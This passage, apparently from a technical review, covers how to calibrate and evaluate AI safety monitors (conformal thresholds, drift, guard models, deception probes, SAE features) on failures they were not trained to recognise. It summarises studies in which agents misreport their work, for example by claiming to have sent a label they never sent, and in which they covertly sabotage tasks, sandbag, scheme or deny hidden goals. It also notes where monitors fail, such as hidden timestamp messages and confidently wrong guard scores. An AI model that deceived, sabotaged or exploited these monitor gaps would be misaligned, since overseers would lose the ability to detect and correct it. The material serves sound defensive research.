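
Even 9,999 leaves a lot to luck. The conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that a developer might have drawn, whereas a company normally has one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe how much the real false-alarm rate varies. For continuous scores it follows a Beta distribution:

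$$\text{false-alarm rate} \sim \text{Beta}(\ell,\; n + 1 - \ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

If many companies each calibrated a monitor on 999 examples with a target rejection rate of 1%, their actual rates would average 1%, but about 7% of the companies would have a rate above 1.5%. With 9,999 examples and a target of 1 in 10,000, the highest score alone sets the threshold, and the actual rate would be more than twice the target about 14% of the time.

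A developer can ask for more certainty. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses a rule that keeps the real rate within the target with 95% confidence. It requires

$$n \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1 - \alpha)}$$

| Target false-alarm rate | Examples needed for any alarm | Examples needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

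The calibration examples must be independent. One of Gao's tests, on web-browsing agents, had only 23 independent tasks for calibration. That was too few even for a 10% target, so the monitor had no valid threshold. Fitting an extreme value distribution to the tail could give a threshold from fewer examples, but only by assuming the tail's shape.

### Rare events and many tests

Suppose a company monitors 10 million conversations, and 100 of them contain harmful behaviour that the catalogue does not cover. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and recall of 45%, the monitor raises 45 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones. Reviewers would have to read about 2,200 flagged conversations to find each real case.

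The same false-alarm rate is much less of a problem when the target is common. Bista and colleagues consider a security team that screens 50,000 emails a day, 1% of which are phishing. At 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, the team gets 450 true alarms and 495 false ones. Nearly half the alarms are real because phishing is a thousand times as common as the unknown behaviour in the first example.

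A company could instead limit the share of alarms that are false. For a batch of $m$ inputs, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values and flags the $k$ smallest, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $qk/m$. The expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs is then at most $q$. Conformal p-values that share a calibration set depend on one another, which invalidates some statistical procedures, but Bates and colleagues prove that this bound still holds on average. Flagging 90 of the 10 million conversations with $q = 0.5$ would require p-values of at most 0.0000045, which are possible only with more than 220,000 calibration conversations. The 45 real cases would also have to score high enough to get p-values that small.

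The calculation so far treats each conversation as one test, but a feature monitor usually checks every token. If it checks 1,000 tokens with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% each, and the tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless conversation is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

Neighbouring tokens are not independent. A developer who doesn't know how they depend on one another can conclude only that the rate per conversation is between 0.1% and 100%, so the rate per token is almost useless for planning.

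Dependence between tokens does not matter if the developer calibrates on whole conversations, because each conversation then contributes only one number. The developer takes the highest score in each calibration conversation, ranks these maxima, and compares the highest score of a new conversation with them. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses this method to detect when a robot is about to fail, taking the highest score from each successful run.

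Setting the false-alarm rate per conversation instead of per token lowers sensitivity. For a 1% rate in a conversation of 1,000 independent tokens, each token would need a rate of about 1 in 100,000. The sample size also becomes the number of conversations instead of the number of tokens.

Checking thousands of features multiplies the number of tests again. If 5,000 features were independent and a harmless conversation had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding each feature's upper limit, 39% of harmless conversations would exceed at least one limit. Dividing a total false-alarm rate of 1% equally among the features would allow each one a rate of 1 in 500,000, which requires 499,999 calibration conversations.

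A cheaper solution is to combine the features into one score before calibrating. The developer could divide each feature's strength by the highest value it reached in a first set of conversations, take the largest ratio across all features and tokens, and calibrate that ratio on a second set. The first set should not supply p-values instead of ratios. With 9,999 conversations in it, those same 39% of harmless conversations would tie at the smallest possible p-value, and no threshold could separate them. (A feature that never fired in the first set needs a minimum value to divide by.)

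Rules that combine features need the same treatment. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model monitor that uses labelled concepts such as "making a threat". The monitor counts a concept as present if it detects it on any token in a window, which usually covers the whole conversation in the paper's experiments. The phishing rule requires the concept of creating content and at least one of three others, such as telling someone to click. If each concept were falsely detected in 10% of conversations, independently of the rest, the rule would fire falsely in 2.7%. Real concepts are correlated, so the developer should count how often the complete rule fires on harmless conversations.

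### High AUROC with low recall

A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss most of the inputs it should catch when its threshold is set for an acceptable false-alarm rate. AUROC averages over all thresholds, but the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate depends only on the highest-scoring 1% of harmless inputs.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this on agents that misreport their own work. They gave agents everyday tasks in simulated apps and put them under pressure, for example by making a file unreadable. One agent that couldn't forward a return label wrote a substitute file and told the user it had sent the label. Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations.

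The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected all 37 deceptive runs at a 5% false-alarm rate, 21 (56.8%) at 2%, and 7 (18.9%) at 1%. If the scores of honest and deceptive runs had followed bell curves of equal width, the same AUROC would have meant about 71% recall at 1%. With only 37 deceptive runs, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drop is too large to dismiss.

The share of harmless runs with a false alarm may be higher than these rates. Zhang and colleagues counted detections per run but set the false-alarm rate per harmless turn, and runs averaged 16 turns. If turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would cause at least one false alarm in about 15% of harmless 16-turn runs, and a 2% rate would cause one in about 28%.

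Gao found a more extreme case with prompt injection, in which text returned by a tool contains instructions that hijack the agent. One activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 for predicting whether an agent would obey the injected instructions. With its threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed.

In both studies, the researchers had examples of the behaviour their probes were meant to detect. A novelty score has no such examples to learn from, so readers should be at least as suspicious of its AUROC. Papers on novelty scores should report recall at a per-conversation false-alarm rate that would be acceptable in deployment.

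### Separate thresholds

An overall false-alarm rate can hide large differences between groups. If 90% of conversations are about common programming languages and have a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, while the other 10% have a rate of 5.5%, the overall rate is 1%. People in the smaller group get flagged eleven times as often, perhaps only because they write in Swahili or use an uncommon programming language.

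In Gao's prompt-injection tests, a comparison monitor that read visible text instead of activations had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall, but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging app Slack. Every case that this monitor or the main activation monitors caught at that threshold also came from Slack, so the overall figures were a poor guide to how the monitors would perform on other tasks.

Calibrating each group separately keeps its false-alarm rate at the target, but every group needs its own calibration set. With a target of 1 in 10,000, twenty groups would need nearly 200,000 conversations. The monitor must also assign each input to a group, and it may assign an unknown input to a group with a lenient threshold.

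Thresholds can also vary with position. An SAE's reconstruction error may rise late in a long text, and a long conversation offers more chances for a high maximum. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* describes a method from robotics, called SAFE, that could help. It measures the mean score $m_t$ and the spread $\sigma_t$ at each step $t$ of successful runs, and uses them to shape a threshold that changes over time. A simple version for a monitor would calibrate the maximum of

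$$\frac{s_t - m_t}{\sigma_t}$$

over a conversation, where $s_t$ is the score at token $t$. A high error at token 20,000 would then count only if it was high for that position. The longest conversations still get more chances to exceed the threshold, so grouping them by length may also be necessary.

### Drift and recalibration

The false-alarm guarantee weakens as ordinary use changes. Bista and colleagues show that if the distributions of harmless inputs at calibration and in deployment differ by $\varepsilon$ in total variation distance (the largest difference in probability that they give to any event), the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha + \varepsilon$. With a target of 10%, a shift of 1% allows a rate of up to 11%, but with a target of 0.01%, the same shift allows up to 1.01%, about a hundred times the target.

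Even a small change in the source of the data can raise the false alarm rate. A phishing detector calibrated for 1% false alarms on one collection of harmless emails had a rate of 2.1% on another. The threshold for Gao's main activation monitor for prompt injection should have kept false alarms below 10% with 95% confidence, but the rate on the test tasks was 18.7%. Gao calculates that chance alone would produce this many false alarms less than 0.2% of the time, so the test tasks probably differed from the calibration tasks.

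Updates to the model are another source of drift. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open language models, updated the models, and tested the old probes on the new activations. Quantization, which stores weights with less precision, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 2% of tests. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, did so in 43%. Across all updates, the probe for harmful requests lost a median of 10 percentage points of recall at a 1% false-alarm rate.

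A new threshold can restore the false-alarm rate after an update, but not the lost recall. To restore recall, Duan realigned the new activations with the old ones. This needed no labels and repaired all 111 damaged probes in a follow-up test. An SAE takes the same kind of activations as input and might degrade similarly, but Duan tested only probes.

Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the updated scoring method, collecting fresh harmless examples, and rescoring them before deploying the new threshold. If a developer uses only conversations that the old monitor passed, the highest-scoring 1% will be missing, and a new 1% threshold will flag about 2% of harmless conversations. Using every conversation can instead set the threshold too high. If five of 9,999 fresh conversations contain the timestamp trick and have the five highest scores, a threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000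 must lie at or above the highest of them, so the recalibrated monitor will accept the trick. Somebody should therefore inspect the highest-scoring examples before adding them to the calibration set.

### Tuning on sample outliers

Strange input that developers already know about, such as gibberish or old jailbreaks, may be much easier to detect than behaviour that nobody has foreseen. An estimate of the miss rate based on such examples could therefore be too low.

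Suppose scores average 0 for known inputs, 4 for gibberish and 1 for a new harmful behaviour, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold | False alarms | Gibberish caught | New behaviour caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 98% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 84% | 2% |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 removes nearly all the false alarms and lowers recall on gibberish by only 14 percentage points, so the change is worthwhile judged by the gibberish alone. But recall on the new behaviour was already low, and the higher threshold loses most of it.

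Relying on samples can lead to a poor choice of score as well as a poor threshold. In the face-recognition test, a method that did very well on known unknowns did poorly on new strangers.

Sample outliers are still useful for finding faults. A monitor that misses gibberish is probably broken, but catching gibberish is an easy test. Developers can make the test harder by holding out whole kinds of outlier and choosing ones close to ordinary use. After using the samples to choose a score, the developer should calibrate the threshold on fresh known data.

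### Choosing a threshold by cost

How many false alarms are worth accepting depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow's work on character recognition, gives the best answer for a classifier that may decline to choose. If a rejection costs $c_r$, an error costs $c_e$ and a correct answer costs nothing, the classifier should reject an input $x$ when

$$1 - \max_j P(j \mid x) > \frac{c_r}{c_e}$$

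The left side is the probability that the most likely class is wrong. If an error is 20 times as bad as a rejection, the classifier should reject whenever that probability exceeds 5%.

The rule needs correct probabilities, which a closed-set classifier can't give for a fox. For a monitor, the relevant quantity is the probability that an input is unknown. Let $f(s)$ and $g(s)$ be the densities of the score among known and unknown inputs, and let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are unknown. If reviewing a harmless input costs $c_f$ and failing to review an unknown one costs $c_m$ more than reviewing it, the monitor should send an input for review when

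$$\frac{g(s)}{f(s)} > \frac{1 - \pi}{\pi} \cdot \frac{c_f}{c_m}$$

If one input in 100,000 is unknown and missing one costs 10,000 times as much as a needless review, the monitor should reject an input only when its score is at least 10 times as likely among unknown inputs as among known ones. If one in a million is unknown, the score must be at least 100 times as likely. Calibration data provide $f$, the distribution of scores among known inputs, and the company can estimate the costs. But it has to guess $\pi$, the fraction of inputs that are unknown, and $g$, the distribution of scores among unknown inputs.

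Gao describes an alternative that avoids part of this problem. It sets a limit on false alarms and catches as many real cases as possible within that limit. If a higher score always means a more suspicious input, the best threshold for that score is the lowest one that stays within the limit, and known data are enough to find it. If reviewers can read 1,000 false alarms from 10 million conversations, the false alarm rate can be at most 1 in 10,000. Catching more of the unknown cases with the same reviewers would require a better scoring method.

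## How monitors perform on behaviour they were not trained to recognise

Commercial guard models, which are language models trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, are hard to test on unforeseen behaviour because companies train them on vast collections of known failures. Finding new failures would be a research project in itself, and developers would soon add them to the next model's training data. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own monitors on a deliberately narrow set of conversations, then testing them on known kinds of failure that they had left out. Their benchmark is called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

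### Seven failures left out of training

The main training set has 85,164 conversations. Feng and colleagues took the prompts from a public dataset, had a language model write replies with varying degrees of harmful intent, and used a second model's scores to label each conversation safe or unsafe. Each of the seven test sets contains one kind of failure. Several involve function calls, which are requests that an assistant sends to other software, for example to create a playlist.

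| Failure | What the assistant does | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Answers a disguised harmful request, such as one written in a cipher | 583 |
| Missing tools | Claims that a failed function call worked, or pretends to have a function that doesn't exist | 1,458 |
| Hidden tool calls | Makes a harmful function call without telling the user | 1,488 |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security flaws | 1,998 |
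| Scheming | Plans in its reasoning to harm the user and avoid detection | 1,006 |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | 2,203 |
| Controlling | Subtly steers the user into harmful behaviour | 1,499 |

The first four sets contain prompts unlike those in training, while the last three pair familiar prompts with new replies.

A judge model searched the training data for each failure and found few matches. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these to the judge's mistakes. The underlying language models' pretraining data surely included text about flattery and insecure code. But the researchers argue that guard models learn what counts as unsafe mostly from later training, so the failures need to be absent only from the data used at that stage.

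Each monitor's threshold is the score that 1% of 2,160 familiar, safe conversations exceed. The unfamiliar sets play no part in choosing it.

### The guard model and the failed function call

The table gives recall at that threshold for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B. The last row averages the seven unfamiliar failures.

| Failure | Guard model | Five guard models | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
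|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
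| Controlling | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Unfamiliar average | 31.3% | 29.5% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The paper's own averages are higher, at 38.8% for the guard model alone and 45.7% with both detectors added, because they include the familiar unsafe conversations. The guard model's recall is 90.8% on familiar failures and 31.3% on unfamiliar ones.

The lies about function calls show how this happens. In one test conversation, a user asks for a gym playlist. The assistant calls the function, gets an error message, and tells the user that the playlist is ready. In the training data, function calls always succeeded and were labelled "safe". Those examples fit both the rule "conversations with function calls are safe" and the rule "honest reports of function calls are safe". Nothing in training favours the second rule, and Feng and colleagues think the guard model learned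 something like the first.

The guard model caught 0.6% of the conversations in this set. A monitor that raised alarms at random would have caught 1%, so the guard model rated these lies as slightly safer than ordinary harmless conversations. It caught no insecure code.

### Adding a measure of novelty

To catch more of these failures, Feng and colleagues add the score of a novelty detector to the guard model's score:

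$$S_{\text{combined}}(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is needed because Mahalanobis distances typically run from 50 to 100, while the guard model's scores are much smaller. The researchers choose the largest $\lambda$ that does not lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so they never tune it on the failures they want to detect.

Adding $\lambda$ times the distance to the guard score can miss unusual inputs when the guard model is confidently wrong. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the threshold is 6. A jailbreak with a guard score of −1 and a distance of 80 gets 7 and triggers an alarm. A lie about a function call with a guard score of −5 and a distance of 100 gets only 5 and passes, although it is more unusual. This may be one reason why the detectors help so little with function calls. Separate thresholds for the two scores could catch the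 lie, but the two alarms together would then have to stay within the 1% false alarm rate.

The ensemble of five guard models was meant to detect novelty through disagreement between the models. It uses the highest of their five scores, so an unfamiliar conversation should score high if even one model gives it a high score. But the models' scores were highly correlated, so the ensemble behaved much like a single guard model. Taking the maximum also raises the scores of harmless conversations, which raises the threshold too.

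Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a single token, it is one divided by the probability the model gave it. The detector uses a model fine-tuned on safe conversations and averages perplexity over all the tokens. Suppose a conversation has 400 tokens and ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 5. If a sycophantic reply contains 150 tokens with a perplexity of 20, the average rises to 10.6. If a lie about a function call contains 10 tokens with a perplexity of 50, the average rises only to 6.1, even though those tokens are much less expected. Feng and colleagues saw this pattern when they coloured tokens by perplexity. Many tokens stood out in a sycophantic reply, but very few did in a conversation with a function call.

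The Mahalanobis detector, fitted to safe training conversations, works best on the guard model's own activation at the last token. Using the original Gemma model's last-token activation instead lowers the detector's average on unfamiliar behaviour from 38.1% to 32.1%.

To see when this distance helps, the researchers plotted the main principal components of the Qwen2.5 32B guard model's activations. Familiar conversations, both safe and unsafe, lay mostly along one line. Sycophantic and controlling replies lay near it, while function calls and insecure code lay far from it. The researchers report that this distance improved recall most for the failures farthest from the line.

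Recall rose most in percentage points on jailbreaks (from 32.0% to 54.2%) and scheming (from 24.8% to 43.4%). The largest relative improvements started from almost nothing, with recall on insecure code rising from 0.0% to 3.2%. So a failure can look clearly different in a plot of activations and still almost never cross the monitor's threshold.

### Larger models and more varied training

A larger guard model might generalise better without a novelty detector. The table gives average recall on the seven unfamiliar failures.

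| Base model | Guard model alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 27.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 33.3% |

Larger models tend to do better, but the smallest Qwen model with both detectors did slightly better than a guard model more than 20 times as large. Gemma 27B is an exception, since the detectors barely improved its performance. Feng and colleagues used the same training settings for every size and suspect that these settings suited the 27B model poorly. None of the six guard models caught any insecure code on its own.

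More varied training data might help too, since commercial guard models are trained on many more kinds of failure than MOOD's training set contains. To test this, the researchers held out each failure in turn and compared two ways of using the other six. In the first, they trained six guard models, each with one of the six failures added to its training data, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the models flagged it. In the second, they trained a single guard model on all six failures.

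| Held-out failure | Original guard model | Any of six guard models | One guard model trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

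If variety in the training data itself helps a model generalise, the last column should show better results than the one before it. It clearly does for scheming and hidden tool calls, but for most failures the two are close. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone. But the comparison may understate the benefit of variety, because six guard models with a false-alarm rate of 1% each could together flag up to 6% of harmless conversations, while the single model is held to 1%.

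Detection of missing tools improved almost entirely because of training on hidden tool calls, the most similar failure. Detection of insecure code, which doesn't closely resemble any of the other six failures, hardly improved.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

MOOD also contains 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili. They are unfamiliar but harmless, so every alarm on them is a false one.

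| Monitor (Gemma 2 9B) | Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard model | 0.0% |
| Guard + perplexity | 10.9% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
| Guard + both | 97.8% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

The Mahalanobis combination flagged harmless Swahili more often than it flagged any of the seven failures. If one conversation in 200 were in Swahili, these alarms would add half a percentage point to the intended 1% false-alarm rate.

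Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut the false-alarm rate to 7.6% without lowering average recall. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can easily remove such false alarms once they have checked that the conversations are harmless. The result is encouraging, though 7.6% is still well above the target, and every other kind of unusual but harmless conversation would need the same treatment. The guard model may have reached 0.0% by passing everything in Swahili, and MOOD has no harmful Swahili conversations that would show whether it does.

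A compromise that needed less computation was to ask an instruction-tuned language model how certain it was that a conversation followed a set of written rules. Combining that uncertainty with the guard model raised the average on unfamiliar behaviour from 31.3% to 34.0%, while flagging only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations.

### Probes trained on one kind of lie

Probes might generalise better than guard models if a model's activations represent a lie the same way whatever the lie is about. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma 2 9B in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They gave the model the same factual statements under two instructions, one to pretend to be honest and one to pretend to be deceptive, and trained a probe to tell the two apart. Because the statements were identical, the probe had to learn the effect of the instruction.

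Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues therefore wrote pairs of instructions for specific kinds of deception, such as exaggeration, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement, chosen on a small validation sample, raised this to 0.721, and choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797. On one dataset of lies told under pressure, the standard probe scored 0.374, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained on lying under pressure scored 0.697 on the same dataset.

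The larger gain depends on choosing each probe after seeing the test labels, so some of it is luck. But when the researchers split each dataset in half, the probe that was best on one half was also best on the other 45% of the time, compared with 6% expected by chance. In a separate test with artificial data, where the kind of deception was known in advance, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of 16 kinds.

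Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception worry them and choose probes to match. That is sensible for foreseen deception, but nobody knows which probe to choose for unforeseen deception, so the gain of 0.032 is the more relevant figure in that case.

The activations contain the necessary information. Probes trained on part of a test dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest of it for nine of the ten datasets. The difficulty is finding the right direction without examples of the new kind of lie.

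SAE features don't seem to help monitors recognise behaviour they were not trained on. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested lie-detection probes on kinds of lie the probes had not been trained on. On a dense layer of Mistral Small 3.1, a linear probe's AUROC ranged from 0.84, for models instructed to lie about themselves, down to 0.13, for models that denied knowing how to do something dangerous. On Gemma 2 27B, probes on SAE features performed about as well as probes on the full activations.

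### Why a probe learns the wrong direction

A toy example shows how an AUROC can fall so far below 0.5. Suppose that in the training data every lie comes from a model playing a character. Lies then have two properties, "contradicts what the model knows" and "speaks in character", and honest answers have neither. A probe that gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 2 scores lies at 3 and honest answers at 0. In a new setting, models tell lies in their own voice and play characters honestly. Lies now score 1 and honest answers score 2. Dropping the second property from the probe would fix the ranking without any new training examples.

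Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for the components worth keeping. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B and described each activation by its 100 main principal components. A probe that uses only a set $S$ of components has the score

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j\,(u_j \cdot x)$$

where $u_j$ is the direction of component $j$ and the weights $w_j$ come from the role-playing data alone. The table gives AUROC on three other kinds of deception: concealing insider trading in a report, denying it when asked, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

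| Test set | All of the activation | Components chosen with test labels | Components chosen by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.881 |
| Insider trading, denial | 0.874 | Little room to improve | Little room to improve |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.662 |

On average, 8 to 15 components were enough to nearly match a probe trained on the test set. But choosing them required labelled examples of the new deception, so the middle column is only an upper limit. Picking the components that the original probe relied on most did not help, because those were the ones that failed to transfer.

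The method in the last column needs no examples of the new deception. A language model read the training passages that were highest and lowest on each component, described the contrast, and rated how well it would generalise. On insider trading reports, keeping the 19 top-rated components closed 78% of the gap to the upper limit; on sandbagging, it closed 25%. A monitor's designer could try the same with SAE features by excluding those whose labels describe the training scenario instead of the behaviour. The evidence so far comes from one model and one training set.

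### Probes that did transfer

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues had much better results in *Telling FIBS* (October 2026). They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model believes to be false. They then tested the probes on agents that were secretly sabotaging their work, for example by disabling a firewall during an ordinary administration task.

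After each step, the monitor inserts a question such as whether the agent did anything the user had not asked for. It scores the activations once with the answer "No" filled in and once with "Yes", and takes the difference:

$$c = f(\text{No}) - f(\text{Yes})$$

The answer "No" is a lie if the agent has sabotaged something, so $c$ should be high in that case and low otherwise.

The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena sabotage tasks and 0.980 on the BashArena ones. The best monitors that read only the agents' visible text and actions scored 0.977 and 0.976. For the largest Qwen model, at a 1% false-alarm rate, one probe flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the sabotage-phase steps than the outside text monitor did.

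The probes also transferred to models that pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Researchers at AISI had trained seven of these models, and Hollinsworth and colleagues trained an eighth, which secretly promotes a fictional cloud company. AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight models, and the cloud-company model had the highest, at 0.997. Earlier work had found probes ineffective on the AISI models.

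Several differences could explain why these probes transferred and others did not. The follow-up question probably matters a great deal, because it turns many kinds of misbehaviour into the same kind of lie. Disabling a firewall and leaking a password have little in common, but an agent that denies either is making a false statement about its own conduct. The probes were not trained on the sabotage, but they were trained on similar lies, since a follow-up question leads to a true or false answer in 76% of the training transcripts.

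The training data also cover more of what the tests require, including assistants that misrepresent earlier tool calls, which is close to a failure that MOOD deliberately left out. The amount of training data seems to matter more than the number of sources. Performance was still improving at the full 153,000 training rows. At 39,000 rows, going from 14 to 28 sources changed average AUROC by at most 0.005. The researchers could not test training on only one source at that size, so some variety may still be necessary.

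The studies also differ in model size. On sabotage, the smallest model in each family gave by far the worst results, and the best results came from models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The probe studies with poor transfer mostly used models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. But size can't be the whole explanation, because probes scored close to the maximum on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model in a test where models gave answers they did not believe.

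The agents' instructions also described the sabotage. The text monitors did not have access to those instructions, but the probe read activations that the instructions had influenced. This difference alone does not explain the result, because steps taken before the sabotage began counted as harmless even though the agent had already read the same instructions. But an agent that drifts into harmful behaviour without such instructions may represent it less clearly.

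A probe can perform poorly when that representation is weak. Researchers trained one model to give wrong answers to maths questions in English, and a probe could hardly detect its denials of this hidden goal, with an AUROC of 0.63. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal until it has seen itself act on it.

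High AUROC overstates how many cases a monitor would catch, as it did for the probes in *AgentDecept*. Across the eight hidden-goal models, the strongest probe had a median AUROC of 0.908 but caught a median of only 40% of lies at a 2% false-alarm rate. The 1% false-alarm threshold for sabotage was set on the test episodes themselves and applied to each step. Honest episodes in SHADE-Arena averaged about 31 steps for the largest Qwen model, so if steps were independent, about 27% of these episodes would contain a false alarm. Hollinsworth and colleagues say false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

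This approach is promising for an agent that knowingly hides messages in file timestamps, because the monitor needs no feature for timestamps if the agent represents its "No" as a lie. It would not help with an agent that runs someone else's script without knowing that the script hides messages, because that agent's "No" is sincere.

### Monitors that use a feature catalogue

None of the monitors in MOOD uses an SAE, and there seems to be no published test of a labelled SAE catalogue on MOOD or a comparable set of held-out language-model failures. The closest study is *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026). Its detector uses SAE features without their labels and learns only from safe text, so every kind of harm is new to it.

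The simpler of its two methods groups safe texts by their SAE features and keeps only the features that fire most often. For a new text with feature strengths $z(x)$, it finds the nearest group average $\mu_c$ and computes

$$s(x) = \sum_{j \in M} \lvert z_j(x) - \mu_{c,j} \rvert$$

where $M$ is the set of features kept. The second method instead adapts the SAE to each group, using a small selection of features, and scores the reconstruction error. The table gives AUROC for safe against unsafe text. The supervised probe had labelled examples of unsafe text to learn from.

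| Model | Distance in SAE features | Reconstruction error | Mahalanobis distance | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.756 | 0.982 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.892 | 0.993 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.913 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.914 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.843 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.901 | 0.983 |

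These are respectable scores for detectors trained without any unsafe examples. The better SAE method beat the Mahalanobis distance on every model, though sometimes narrowly. Reconstruction error outperformed feature distance on four of the six models.

$M$ excludes features that almost never fire on safe text, so the sudden appearance of one can hardly affect the feature distance score. The method therefore mostly detects changes in familiar features, as the familiarity hypothesis would predict. Reconstruction error is more likely to register something that the selected features leave out, which might explain its advantage on some models.

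The best evidence on monitors that report named features while a system is running comes from robots. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on networks that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They named features by rule, with labels such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". In the strictest test, a name counted only if it still fitted at least 90% of the feature's firings from new starting positions and on an unseen task.

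The alarm was trained on successful and failed attempts to recognise patterns of named features that precede a failure. On a network called π0.5 in simulation, it had an AUROC of 0.991, against 0.988 for a monitor that used the full activation, and raised half as many false alarms. Restricting the monitor to named features therefore did not reduce detection in this test. The failures in these new attempts were mostly of kinds already present in the training data.

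Describing the failures was much harder. A language model turned the active features into a short diagnosis, which named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases on another network, OpenVLA. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the catalogue, which lacks concepts for some stages of the task. In one experiment with a real robot, a common mistake was to confuse never grasping the lid with failing to put it in place. The alarm correctly detected a failure in these cases, but the diagnosis was wrong because features for holding the lid fired briefly when the robot wasn't holding it.

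The same robot also had to stack two cups inside a third. The best monitor caught every attempt that failed on the second cup. It caught none that failed on the first cup, because those attempts ended before reaching any state the monitor had learned.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that, for images, an SAE can detect a concept it never saw in training by reusing features from other concepts, but may recognise only some examples of it. A monitor could therefore flag a few cases of a new behaviour and lead its users to think it catches the rest.

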